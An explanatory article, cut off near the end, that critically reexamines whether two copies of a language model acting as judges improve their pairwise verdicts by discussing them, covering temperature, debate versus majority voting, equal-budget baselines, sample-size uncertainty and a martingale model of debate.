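# Self-discussion in language models: can two copies of one model improve each other's judgements?

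## What it means for a model to discuss a judgement with itself

In self-discussion, two copies of one language model exchange views on a question, and each may then keep or change its answer. A language model writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece from those that its training has made likely. Two copies have had the same training, so both have learned the same things. They usually differ in one setting, the temperature, which controls how random those choices are. Li, Patel and Du (2023), in *PRD*, had copies of one model discuss which of two long answers was better. They reported that discussion greatly improved the judgements of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, but did little to improve those of the stronger GPT-4.

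It is not obvious why a model would gain from discussing a judgement with a copy of itself. Two people may each know facts that the other lacks, but the copy knows nothing that the model doesn't. The copy can offer a different line of reasoning, because a model rarely writes the same response to a question twice. But collecting several answers is known to improve results even without discussion, so any gain could come from having a second answer rather than from discussing it.

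### Judge models and pairwise verdicts

A judge model is a language model that assesses text, most often text from another model. Researchers turned to judge models because open-ended questions, such as a request to explain inflation, have no answer key that a program can check against, and paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three forms of the job. The judge may score a single answer, grade an answer against a reference solution, or read a question with two answers and name the better one or declare a tie. The 2023 self-discussion experiment used the last form, called pairwise comparison.

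Researchers still measure judge models against human opinion. Zheng and colleagues defended such judges by pointing out that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) still treats human preference as an important reference for checking automated judges. Judge models also have known faults, including position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Given pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 returned the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and GPT-3.5 only 46%. A cautious experimenter therefore asks twice, with the answers swapped, and counts a win only if the same answer wins both times.

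In Li and colleagues' set-up, the judge receives a question and two candidate answers. One question, originally from an internet forum, asks whether people resisted the joint-stock company when it was first invented, and one of the candidate answers traces such ventures back to Assyrian traders around 1900 BC. The judge is instructed to compare the answers on three points: unsupported information, core information (whether the answer contains the information the question calls for) and coherence. It writes out its comparison, then puts the digit 1 or 2 alone on the last line.

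That digit is the verdict. It counts as right if it matches the choice of most of the human annotators, and the judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right. With two options and no ties, random guessing would score about 50%. Only one to three experts assessed each question, and their agreement ranged from 0.4 to 0.65. Another set of experts would probably have accepted some of the verdicts that count as wrong, so no judge should be expected to reach 100%.

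### What temperature does

At every step a language model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or part of a word. A formula named the softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the program draws the next token at random according to them. Temperature enters just before the softmax: the program divides every score by a number T. In the form that Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, give, the probability of a token i with score s(i) is

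p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j. A low T stretches the gaps between scores and so sharpens the model's leaning towards the top token. A high T shrinks the gaps and flattens it. At T = 0, by convention, the program always takes the token with the highest score, and the output no longer varies. The device is older than today's chatbots: *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) has the same T, normally set to 1.

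Suppose a judge model is about to write its last line and can choose between only two tokens, "1" with a score of 2.0 and "2" with a score of 1.6. At T = 1 it writes "1" about 60% of the time. The 2023 experiment used a cool variant at T = 0.2 and a hot variant at T = 0.8. Dividing the scores by T gives 10 and 8 for the cool variant, which writes "1" 88% of the time, and 2.5 and 2.0 for the hot variant, which writes it 62% of the time. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) starts from probabilities instead, raising each to the power 1/T and then rescaling them to add up to 1, which gives the same results. At T = 0.2 this means taking the fifth power, which turns 60 to 40 into 88 to 12.

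Both variants choose answer 1 more often than answer 2, the cool one 88% of the time and the hot one 62%. The scores depend on the trained network and the text it is given. Temperature is applied to them only afterwards, so it cannot add information or reverse the order of two options. The cool variant is therefore right more often if answer 1 is better, and the hot variant is right more often if answer 2 is better. In the second case, the hot variant does better only because it chooses the lower-scoring answer more often, though it has no more information than the cool one.

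The two-token example leaves out the text a judge writes before its verdict, usually a paragraph or more. Each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores, so an unlikely word early on can change the whole comparison. Over a complete review, the hot and cool variants may therefore differ in more than the strength of a shared leaning. Wu and colleagues describe a competition mathematics problem that a small model solved in 2 of 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) describes a trade-off between diversity and reliability, with more errors and nonsense among the samples as the temperature rises. Some randomness is still necessary, because two copies that both ran at T = 0 would write identical reviews of the same prompt and have nothing to discuss.

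Some newer models don't let the user set the temperature. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message rejecting a temperature of 0.2 and allowing only the default of 1. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that Anthropic model ignores the setting. Copies of such models can still disagree by chance, but users can't run them at different temperatures.

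### Debate, voting and revising alone

Self-discussion is one of a family of procedures called debate, in which several instances of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The standard version comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which mostly used three copies of one model and two rounds.

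1. Each copy receives the question alone and writes an answer with its reasoning.
2. The program pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt, and asks it to use them as additional advice and give an updated answer.
3. All copies write their new answers at the same time.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds. If the copies still disagree at the end, the commonest answer wins.

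Du and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about the total number of gems in a treasure chest, which holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy makes a mistake in its algebra and answers 225. The other works out that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and correctly answers 595. After reading this, the first copy corrects its count of the rubies but still miscounts the emeralds, and answers 560. After one more exchange, it answers 595. Nobody tells either copy which answer is correct, and nothing in the procedure would stop the second copy from adopting the first copy's wrong answer instead.

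The copies in this scheme are interchangeable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Discussion of Large Language Models*, express this as a symmetry, in that permuting the agents doesn't change the procedure, since all begin in the same state and diverge only through their first answers. The self-discussion of Li and colleagues breaks this symmetry because the copies run at different temperatures and speak in turn, so that one leads. Each copy first writes its own review. They then take up to four turns, and at each turn the speaker sees both reviews and the discussion so far.

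A simpler way to use several answers is to count them. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) ask a model to reason step by step. They draw m responses to the same prompt, each generated without access to the others. They then discard the reasoning and keep the most common of the final answers a₁ to aₘ. This method is called self-consistency, or majority vote over samples.

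The argument for voting is that different lines of correct reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. One of the problems in the 2022 paper concerns a cyclist on a 60-mile trip who stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The model's most likely response puts the two stops 40 miles apart. Two sampled responses get the correct answer of 25, one by calculating 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by calculating 45 − 20. Voting requires answers that a program can match with one another, which is easy in pairwise judging because the verdict is either 1 or 2. But with only two options, every mistaken sample is a vote for the same wrong verdict. Voting therefore helps on questions that the model gets right more often than not, and hurts on the rest.

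In solo revision, a model rereads its own earlier answer, criticises it and writes a new one, as it might in a debate but without other participants. Du and colleagues used this as a baseline, which they called reflection. Li and colleagues take care to distinguish their method from Self-Refine, a well-known form of solo revision. Self-Refine aims to improve performance on tasks and uses one fixed temperature, while their method aims to improve evaluations and uses two. The difference in purpose has no bearing on the mechanism. The difference in temperature matters only if it affects the results, which an experiment has to show. When a copy changes its verdict after a discussion, it may have responded to the other copy's argument or only taken a second look, and a comparison with solo revision can distinguish between these explanations.

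### Why the budgets have to match

A debate generates more answers than a single query does. Three copies that write in three rounds produce nine answers, and if their final verdict beats one answer from one copy, the improvement may come from the exchange or just from the extra attempts. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates the two. Each of N agents first draws an answer independently, then T rounds of exchange follow, and a final vote turns the N answers into one. With no rounds of exchange (T = 0), this procedure is a majority vote over samples, so whatever the exchange adds must appear as a difference between the debate's result and that vote's.

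Setting T to zero removes some of the computation as well as the discussion, so a fair comparison replaces that computation with more independent samples. This is an equal-budget control. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compare a debate of three agents over three rounds with a vote over nine independent samples, a debate of five agents with fifteen samples, and a debate of seven with twenty-one. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, point out that when six agents debate, the first six queries are the same as six independent samples. The methods first differ at the seventh query, which debate uses to reply to earlier answers and independent sampling uses for a fresh attempt.

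Whether two methods have equal budgets depends on the unit. Wang and colleagues consider queries, tokens and price, and prefer tokens, counting those the model reads as well as those it writes. By that measure, matching the number of answers gives debate a larger budget, because each agent rereads the others' answers in every round. In the comparison by Ferreira and colleagues, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as voting, although the two methods wrote nearly the same number.

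By the same reasoning, a discussion between two judges should be compared with a vote over a similar number of independent verdicts. Two opening reviews and four turns make up to six pieces of writing, so the vote should include about six verdicts, preferably five or seven to avoid ties. A vote over only the two opening verdicts would not be a useful control, because they would either agree, leaving nothing to settle, or tie.

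The first question about self-discussion is therefore whether the exchange itself helps, over and above the extra answers that come with it. The second is whether the help depends on how capable the model is, as the contrast between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests. Here it is useful to look at individual changes of verdict. A corrective flip turns a wrong verdict into a right one and a harmful flip does the reverse, so that

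accuracy after = accuracy before + corrective flips − harmful flips,

with each term as a share of all questions. A judge that is right on 60 questions in 100 has 40 that a discussion could correct; that share is its headroom. A judge that is right on 90 has ten, and 90 that a discussion could spoil. A stronger model could gain less for this reason alone, even if it discussed just as well. It could also gain less because its remaining mistakes are shared errors, which every copy makes and no copy is in a position to correct. A smaller rise in accuracy fits both explanations, and to choose between them one needs the flips in each direction as well as the totals.

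## The 2023 experiment with GPT-3.5, Claude and GPT-4

The self-discussion result comes from a paper mainly about how to rank language models. Li and colleagues objected to letting one strong model judge all the others, because judge models tend to favour their own answers and answers in certain positions in the prompt. They tried two remedies. In peer rank, many models judge every pair of answers, and the votes of the better models count for more. In peer discussion, two judge models discuss a pair of answers and try to agree. The main results cover six pairings of judges. Three combine different models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude), and the other three pair each model with a copy of itself run at a higher temperature. The preprint appeared in 2023, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2024.

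### The questions and their human judges

Xu, Song and colleagues had collected the 140 questions from two Reddit forums, one for simple explanations and one for history, for *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023). They drew 20 questions from each of seven fields: biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology and history. In 75 of the pairs, one answer is by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and the other is a popular answer by a person. In the other 65, people wrote both answers, and forum users had given one of them more votes.

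The experts who compared the answers were freelancers with at least a bachelor's degree in the field. They reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. Biology and history had three experts each, physics and economics had two each, and the remaining fields had one each, so the "majority" verdict is one person's opinion on 60 of the 140 questions.

The agreement figures of 0.4 to 0.65 are values of Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

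κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the share of cases in which two experts agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. With two options that come up equally often, Pₑ is 0.5. A kappa of 0.40, the value for economics, then means that two experts agreed on about 70% of the questions, and the 0.65 for history means about 82%.

Two people can't form a majority when they disagree. The kappas of 0.50 for physics and 0.40 for economics imply about five such splits in physics and six in economics. Xu and colleagues probably left these out when they tested automatic scoring methods against their experts, because they used 129 pairs, eleven fewer than 140. Li and colleagues seem to have kept them, because most of their scores correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 140 and would be impossible with 129. If so, the right verdict on about eleven questions must have been decided in some other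 way.

Xu and colleagues also report two figures to compare with judge models' scores. They estimate that two experts agree on about 80% of pairs, and they found that always picking the longer answer matched the experts on 68%. They concluded that a single overall score for answer quality is not meaningful, because experts weigh completeness, factual accuracy and ease of reading differently.

### Reviews, prompts and turns

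Li and colleagues used the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the first version of Claude. They ran the models at a low temperature unless a pairing required a high one.

The three criteria in the review prompt come from guidelines that OpenAI wrote for human annotators. Those guidelines give the most weight to unsupported information, which annotators should assume is false, and the least to coherence. The prompt lists the three criteria without ranking them. It also includes an instruction to ignore the order of the answers, but this doesn't remove position bias. The judge can check claims only against what it learned in training.

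The prompt for each turn of the discussion identifies the model as reviewer A, discussing with reviewer B, or the reverse. The leader's review comes before the other reviewer's. The prompt ends with instructions for the model to decide whether to change its preference, explain its decision, and give its verdict again. The reviewers alternate, so in a four-turn discussion the leader writes the first and third turns and the other reviewer writes the second and fourth.

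The wording of this prompt made a large difference. In a preliminary test with GPT-4 and Claude, with the first speaker chosen at random, a generic request to pick the preferred answer gave an accuracy of 0.686. Naming the criteria raised it to 0.720, telling each model its role raised it to 0.729, and doing both raised it to 0.743. That last increase over the generic request amounts to eight questions in 140, one more than GPT-4 gained by discussing with itself. Li and colleagues report separate results for the best prompt, but they chose it using the same 140 questions, which slightly inflates its accuracy.

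The sample discussions, all between different models, show how irregular the process can be. On a question about the joint-stock company, GPT-3.5 initially preferred the short answer that addressed the question directly, and Claude preferred the long one about Assyrian merchants. GPT-3.5 opened the discussion with only the digit 2. Claude kept its preference and explained that the short answer lacked evidence. GPT-3.5 then switched, which is how one would expect a discussion to work, whichever answer the experts preferred. On whether Frederick Douglass could swim, GPT-4 and Claude chose the same answer in their initial reviews, but Claude switched to the other answer on its first turn and back on its second.

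In a discussion of why people go bald on top of the head, Claude corrected its choice but then reversed the correction. One answer, by GPT-3, covered hormones and exposure to the sun. The other, by a person, described a single theory about tension in the scalp. An expert whom Xu and colleagues quote preferred the GPT-3 answer for its completeness. Claude first chose the human answer, then changed to the GPT-3 answer after reading GPT-4's review. On its next turn, it wrote that it saw no need to change its original preference and went back to the human answer. In a fourth discussion, about bank cards, GPT-3.5 twice announced that it was changing its preference to the answer it had preferred from the start. A model's statements about changing its mind are therefore a poor guide to whether it has done so, and only changes in the digits it gives for its preference should be counted.

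Li and colleagues stopped the discussions at four turns because most had reached agreement by then, though those about baldness and bank cards had not. The paper's definition of accuracy does not specify which verdict counts when the reviewers still disagree.

### The scores against three baselines

The self-discussion scores on the 140 questions were as follows. "Alone" means the initial review, before any discussion.

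| Model | Cool variant alone | Hot variant alone | Discussion, cool variant leads | Discussion, hot variant leads | Discussion, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.579 | 0.650 | 0.664 | 0.686 | 0.681 |
| Claude | 0.664 | 0.707 | 0.693 | 0.671 | 0.680 |
| GPT-4 | 0.729 | 0.757 | 0.779 | 0.757 | 0.779 |

Li and colleagues compare the cool variant alone with the discussion that it led. GPT-3.5 rose from 0.579 to 0.664, and they wrote that weaker models can "substantially" improve themselves. GPT-4 rose from 0.729 to 0.779, which they called "little improvement". GPT-3.5 gained about 12 questions and GPT-4 about 7, so the gains they described so differently were only about five questions apart.

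The difference between GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's gains almost disappears when they are measured as a percentage fall in errors. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 59 questions before the discussion and 47 after it, a fall of 20%. GPT-4 was wrong on 38 and then on 31, a fall of 18%.

Li and colleagues also judge gains by different standards. When GPT-4 rose from 0.729 to 0.743 in discussion with Claude, a gain of two questions, they gave this as an example of stable improvement. GPT-4 gained seven questions with its own copy, yet they singled it out as the model that self-discussion failed to help. GPT-4 with itself has the highest scores in the table, with 0.779 in random order and 0.786 with the best prompt, against 0.729 and 0.740 for GPT-4 with Claude. Even before any discussion, the hot variant of GPT-4 scored 0.757, above the best result from any pairing of different models (0.750, from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5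 with GPT-3.5 leading).

A larger problem is that the baseline is the cool variant, which did worse than the hot variant in all three models, by ten questions for GPT-3.5, six for Claude and four for GPT-4. In Li and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3.5 gained 12 questions when the cool variant led a discussion. Asking the hot variant once, at a temperature of 0.8, gained ten, so the discussion scored only two questions higher than the hot variant alone.

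The next table shows the gains in percentage points with the discussion in random order, which avoids choosing a leader after seeing the results. The approximate number of questions is in brackets.

| Model | Gain over the cool variant | Gain over the better variant | Gain over the mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +10.2 (14) | +3.1 (4) | +6.7 (9) |
| Claude | +1.6 (2) | −2.7 (−4) | −0.6 (−1) |
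| GPT-4 | +5.0 (7) | +2.2 (3) | +3.6 (5) |

The mean is the fairest baseline because it is the accuracy expected from picking one of the two opening verdicts at random. Compared with the mean, GPT-3.5 got nine more questions right and GPT-4 got five more. Compared with the better variant, GPT-3.5 got four more right and GPT-4 got three more, which reduced each model's errors by about 9%.

Claude doesn't fit the pattern of weaker models gaining more. Its accuracy was between those of the other two models, so its gain should have been too, but it ended slightly below the mean of its two variants. It also ended below its better variant whichever variant led, even with the best prompt, which reached 0.693. Li and colleagues drew their contrast from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they tested only three models, so Claude makes up a third of the evidence.

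It is unclear why the hot variants did better. Temperature can't add information, and *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) later found no such advantage: a single call to a judge model was right 71–73% of the time at every temperature tried, from 0 to 1. Chance is a plausible explanation for the 2023 result. Li and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.040 for the hot GPT-3.5 and 0.026 for the cool one, so the gap of 0.071 is only about one and a half times the standard deviation expected for the difference between two runs. If the two variants are really about equally accurate, the cool GPT-3.5 had an unlucky score, and measuring improvement from that score overstates what the discussion achieved.

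The table also has no row for a vote over several samples or for solo revision. Although Li and colleagues distinguish their method from Self-Refine, they didn't test a copy that reread its own review alone. Any of the nine questions that GPT-3.5 gained over the mean could therefore have come from a second look or from extra attempts. In the 2026 test, combining the results of eight separate calls to the judge at temperature 1 gained 9.8 points over a single call, with no exchange between the calls.

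Reviewing all 140 questions once with GPT-4 cost Li and colleagues about $20, and GPT-4's share of the discussions with Claude cost about $24. GPT-3.5 was 20 to 30 times cheaper, so at that rate its reviews and discussions with itself would have cost no more than about $5. GPT-3.5 scored 0.681 after discussing with itself, while GPT-4 at its low-temperature setting scored 0.729 without any discussion.

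### How much 140 questions can settle

Another set of 140 questions would have given different scores, even if the models had behaved in exactly the same way. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy A measured on N questions:

SE = √(A(1 − A)/N).

With N = 140, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points for the cool GPT-3.5 and 3.5 points for GPT-4 after discussion, and about 4 points throughout the table. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the interval for the cool GPT-3.5's true accuracy runs from about 50% to 66%.

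A comparison of two scores on the same questions can be more precise than this suggests, because both methods are tested on the same easy and hard cases. Wang found that in practice the difference between two models' accuracies has about the same standard error as a single accuracy. By this rule of thumb, a difference on 140 questions must be at least about 8 points to be significant at the 5% level. In Li and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3.5's gain of 8.5 points is roughly at that threshold, and GPT-4's gain of 5.0 points is below it.

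Showing that GPT-3.5 gained more than GPT-4 takes stronger evidence than showing that either model gained, because it compares two gains that each have their own error. The gains differ by 3.5 points. If each has a standard error of about 4 points and the errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of nearly 6 points. The experiment is therefore far too small to show that self-discussion helped GPT-3.5 more than it helped GPT-4.

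Wang's rule comes from pairs of different models. A discussion that starts from the model's own review may leave most verdicts unchanged, and the error would then be smaller by an amount that depends on how many verdicts flip. If GPT-3.5's net gain of 12 came from 12 corrective flips and no harmful ones, a result this one-sided would occur by chance about once in 2,000 experiments. If it came from 30 corrective and 18 harmful flips, a gap of that size in either direction would occur by chance about one time in nine. For GPT-4, seven corrective flips and no harmful ones would be significant, but 17 and 10 would not. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that researchers compute such question-level differences for this reason, but the 2023 accuracy table gives only totals.

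Li and colleagues report a standard deviation for every score, usually between 0.011 and 0.040. These figures presumably describe the spread over repeated runs, which does not account for luck in the choice of questions. Wang illustrates this with two models that each give the same answers every time they take a test. One is right on 50 of 100 true-or-false questions and the other on 52. Repeating the test would show no spread, but the second model may well do worse than the first on the next 100 questions.

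The paper marks two of the self-discussion scores as statistically significant: 0.686 for GPT-3.5 with the hot variant leading, and 0.779 for GPT-4 with the cool variant leading. These marks don't support the wording of the text, which cites the unmarked 0.664 in its sentence about substantial improvement and the marked 0.779 in its sentence about little improvement. The marks are limited evidence, though, because the table's caption doesn't identify the test or the score used for comparison.

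The human verdicts add uncertainty too, since two experts probably split on about eleven questions, more than the seven that GPT-4 gained. GPT-4's accuracy of 77.9% is close to the 80% rate at which one expert agrees with another. A judge can score above 80%, because it can match the majority of three experts more often than it matches any one of them. But on 60 questions the target is a single expert's choice, and a judge as good as another expert would match it only about 80% of the time. After discussion, GPT-3.5 was about as accurate as the rule of always choosing the longer answer, which scored 68% on a slightly smaller set.

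Position bias is a further complication. In the pairs of human and GPT-3 answers, GPT-3.5's initial reviews chose the GPT-3 answer 74% of the time when it came first and 59% when it came second. The human experts' rates were 58% and 59%. These percentages fit a design in which each pair appeared in only one order, 38 with the GPT-3 answer first and 37 with the human answer first. Without a verdict in the opposite order, a judge's errors include any caused by position. After discussion, GPT-3.5's rates were 67% and 59%, which reduced the gap from 14 points to about 9. Discussion may well have helped GPT-3.5 by weakening this bias, but the later figures include its exchanges with GPT-4 and Claude, so they don't show what a copy of GPT-3.5 could do.

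### Summaries and a second question set

Li and colleagues also tested discussion on rating news summaries. They used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries of 100 articles. People had scored each summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and Li and colleagues averaged the four scores. Because there is no right verdict in this task, they measured how closely a model's ratings followed the human ones, using two rank correlations, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ. Both are 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Only GPT-3.5 discussed with itself in this test.

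| Measure | Cool variant alone | Hot variant alone | Discussion, cool variant leads | Discussion, hot variant leads | Discussion, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.262 | 0.211 | 0.264 | 0.340 | 0.334 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.251 | 0.178 | 0.207 | 0.328 | 0.264 |

This time the high-temperature variant did worse, which is one more reason to doubt that a high temperature makes a better judge. It also makes the result more favourable to discussion than any result on the 140 questions. In random order, the discussion beat both variants on both measures, so the gain can't come simply from adopting the better variant's judgements. GPT-3.5 in discussion with itself even beat GPT-4 alone, which had a ρ of 0.293 and a τ of 0.233.

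The gain was uneven, though. When the cool variant led the discussion, ρ hardly moved from that variant's own score and τ fell. In random order, τ was only 0.013 above the cool variant's. Li and colleagues report that the variances of all scores were below 0.06. If they meant standard deviations, that bound is nearly as large as the 0.072 by which ρ rose in random order. If they did mean variances, the bound is too loose to be useful. The test also included no self-discussion by GPT-4 or Claude, so it can't show whether weaker models benefit more. It supports the narrower claim that GPT-3.5 improved after discussing with itself.

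Li and colleagues compared discussion directly with voting in one small test, which used answers by GPT-3.5 and an open model, Vicuna-13b, to a separate set of 80 questions. Ties were possible, so guessing among the three outcomes would have scored about a third. GPT-4 agreed with the human annotators on 35% of the comparisons when judging alone and on 36.75% after a discussion with Claude. A simple vote among all the judge models reached 43.75%, and a vote that gave better models more weight reached 46.25%. Voting therefore beat discussion by at least 7 percentage points, but it drew on more models, so the two methods didn't use equal amounts of compute. None of the judges was a copy of another.

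### Speaking first and holding an opinion

In the summary test, the same two GPT-3.5 variants reached a ρ of 0.264 when the cool one spoke first and 0.340 when the hot one did. Li and colleagues found that a reviewer who led a discussion was less likely to change its verdict than one who followed. The leader commits to a verdict on the first turn, and the follower begins by replying to it.

Later work on debates between different models has found the same advantage. In *When Order Matters* (2026), two weak agents and one strong agent spoke in turn and a majority decided the answer. When the strong agent spoke first, it had much more influence than when it spoke last, and the final answers were more accurate. Statistical tests confirmed both effects. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent debated in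 all six possible orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, all the agents leaned right in the early rounds if the Republican spoke first and left if the Democrat did, but the difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks.

In four of the six pairings in 2023, the discussion was more accurate when the weaker judge led, which is the opposite of what we would expect if leaders prevail. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.750 with GPT-3.5 leading and 0.714 with GPT-4 leading. GPT-3.5 and Claude also did better with GPT-3.5 leading (0.700 against 0.671). In their self-discussions, Claude and GPT-4 each did better when the less accurate cool variant led. The two exceptions were GPT-4 and Claude, which did better by two questions with GPT-4 leading, and GPT-3.5's self-discussion, which did better when its more accurate hot variant led.

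These gaps are all five questions or fewer, so they may be due to chance. The leader's advantage could also be weaker here than in the debates in *When Order Matters*, because both reviewers write a full review before the discussion starts and the follower speaks last. Changing the leader moved each model's score by about three questions. This matters for self-discussion because GPT-4's entire gain over its better variant was also three questions.

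Li and colleagues also counted how often each model kept its preference when the other reviewer disagreed. GPT-4 did so in 174 discussions, Claude in 94 and GPT-3.5 in 76, and the researchers concluded that stronger models are firmer in their opinions. These are counts rather than rates, so a model that met more disagreement had more chances to keep its preference. This probably doesn't explain the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, because every disagreement between those two gave both a chance, and their number of chances could differ only through their disagreements with Claude.

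Holding to an opinion helps a judge that is usually right. GPT-4 started at 73% accuracy and GPT-3.5 at 58%, so when GPT-3.5 yielded to GPT-4, it would usually have been correcting a mistake. The counts come from discussions between different models, one of which was more accurate. Two copies of GPT-4 would both tend to hold to their opinions, and neither would have much better reason to do so than the other.

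## What discussion between two copies can add in theory

Suppose that two copies of a judge model give their verdicts without seeing each other's, and that a coin toss settles every disagreement. Let p₁ and p₂ be their accuracies, and b the share of questions on which both are right. Only the first copy is right on a share p₁ − b and only the second on p₂ − b, and the coin picks the right verdict in half of these cases. The accuracy of the pair is therefore

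b + ½(p₁ − b) + ½(p₂ − b) = (p₁ + p₂)/2.

Because b cancels out, the pair does exactly as well as the average of its members, whether they make the same mistakes or completely different ones. A third voter would change this, because three voters can't tie. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority verdict is right 65% of the time. With two copies, any gain over the average must come from the discussion or from the extra verdicts the copies write during it. For example, a copy could ignore every argument and side with the majority of the verdicts so far, which would amount to a small vote.

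If discussion replaces the coin, accuracy is the copies' mean accuracy plus d(s − ½), where d is the share of questions on which their opening verdicts differ and s is the share of those disputes that discussion settles correctly. This assumes that the copies keep the verdicts on which they agreed. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5's discussion in random order ended 6.7 points above the mean of its two variants. For a gain that large, the variants must have disagreed on at least 13% of the questions, or about 19 of the 140, even if discussion settled every dispute correctly. If they disagreed on 30%, they needed to settle 72% of the disputes correctly.

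### The break-even ratio

The same gain looks different from the position of a single judge that starts with accuracy p. Let c be the share of its wrong verdicts that discussion corrects, and h the share of its right verdicts that discussion spoils. Wrong verdicts make up 1 − p of the total and right ones make up p, so

gain = (1 − p)c − ph.

This is positive only if c/h is greater than p/(1 − p). For the cool GPT-3.5, with p = 0.579, the break-even ratio is about 1.4. For the cool GPT-4, with p = 0.729, it is about 2.7, and for a judge that is right 90% of the time it is 9. If both 2023 models corrected 30% of their mistakes and spoiled 15% of their right verdicts, GPT-3.5 would gain 4 points and GPT-4 would lose nearly 3.

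A judge can reach the break-even ratio without any reasoning, by discarding its verdict and drawing a new one at random from the same model. If it gets a question right with probability q, it goes from wrong to right with probability (1 − q)q and from right to wrong with probability q(1 − q). These are equal, so the two kinds of flip cancel on average over any mixture of easy and hard questions. A judge like GPT-4 that corrects mistakes at 2.7 times the rate at which it overturns right verdicts has therefore done no better than a redraw. The same is true of a judge that always adopts the verdict of an identical copy. Discussion helps only if it does better than a redraw, and this is the standard for the flip rates that researchers measured in 2026.

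Anything that makes the first answer more accurate raises the ratio, including a better prompt. In a 2023 study of symmetry between agents, Wang and colleagues tested discussion on logical inference problems with prompts of increasing quality. The gains from discussion shrank as the prompts improved, and a single query with a carefully designed prompt did about as well as the discussions.

### Beliefs as counts

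Choi and colleagues built a mathematical model of debate in which, on average, agents do no better than this redraw. They represent an agent's opinion on a question by a positive number, or count, for each possible answer. To respond, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over the ways to divide 100% among the options, and then draws an answer using those probabilities. Over both steps, the chance of giving an answer is its count divided by the sum of all the counts, and this fraction is the agent's belief in the answer. In each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every peer that gave it.

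An agent might have a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so that its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It then reads one answer from a copy with the same counts.

- With probability 0.6 the copy is right. The counts become 4 and 2, and the belief rises to 0.667.
- With probability 0.4 the copy is wrong. The counts become 3 and 3, and the belief falls to 0.5.

The expected belief is 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, the same as before. Other numbers give the same result. If the counts add up to S and the agent reads n answers, each right with probability p, the right answer's expected count is pS + pn and the new total is S + n, so the expected belief is still p.

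Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever it equals the average belief of the agents it reads. This means that the belief's expected next value always equals its present value. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition. The process resembles Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly takes a ball from an urn at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The mixture can drift a long way towards either colour, but its expected composition never changes. Likewise, both copies may end a debate sure of the right answer or sure of the wrong one.

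The theorem also covers a model revising its answer alone. The proof assumes that all agents write at the same time, while the 2023 reviewers took turns. By the same arithmetic, taking turns doesn't change the average if both copies start with the same counts.

If hot and cool variants start with different beliefs, the condition fails for each of them. Suppose an agent with counts of 3 and 2 and an agent with counts of 4 and 1 each read one answer from the other. On average, the first agent's belief rises from 0.6 to 0.633 and the second's falls from 0.8 to 0.767, so their mean stays at 0.7. Choi and colleagues show that the expected mean also stays the same in any fully connected group whose members have equal total counts. Discussion in this model therefore gives two unequal copies the same expected accuracy as the coin toss, which is the mean of their separate accuracies.

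In larger groups, discussion can make a final vote less useful, because copies that read the same text tend to give similar answers, and similar votes add less information. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) express this in *Learning from Self-Debate* as an effective number of voters, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ measures how strongly the answers of N agents are correlated. With ρ = 0.5, five copies are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones.

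### Debate against a vote on seven question sets

Choi and colleagues tested these ideas with two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama3.1-8B. Five copies of one model, all at temperature 1, answered 100 to 300 questions from each of seven sets: arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common sense, and human preferences. The next table gives average accuracy over the seven sets when every copy reads all the others' answers.

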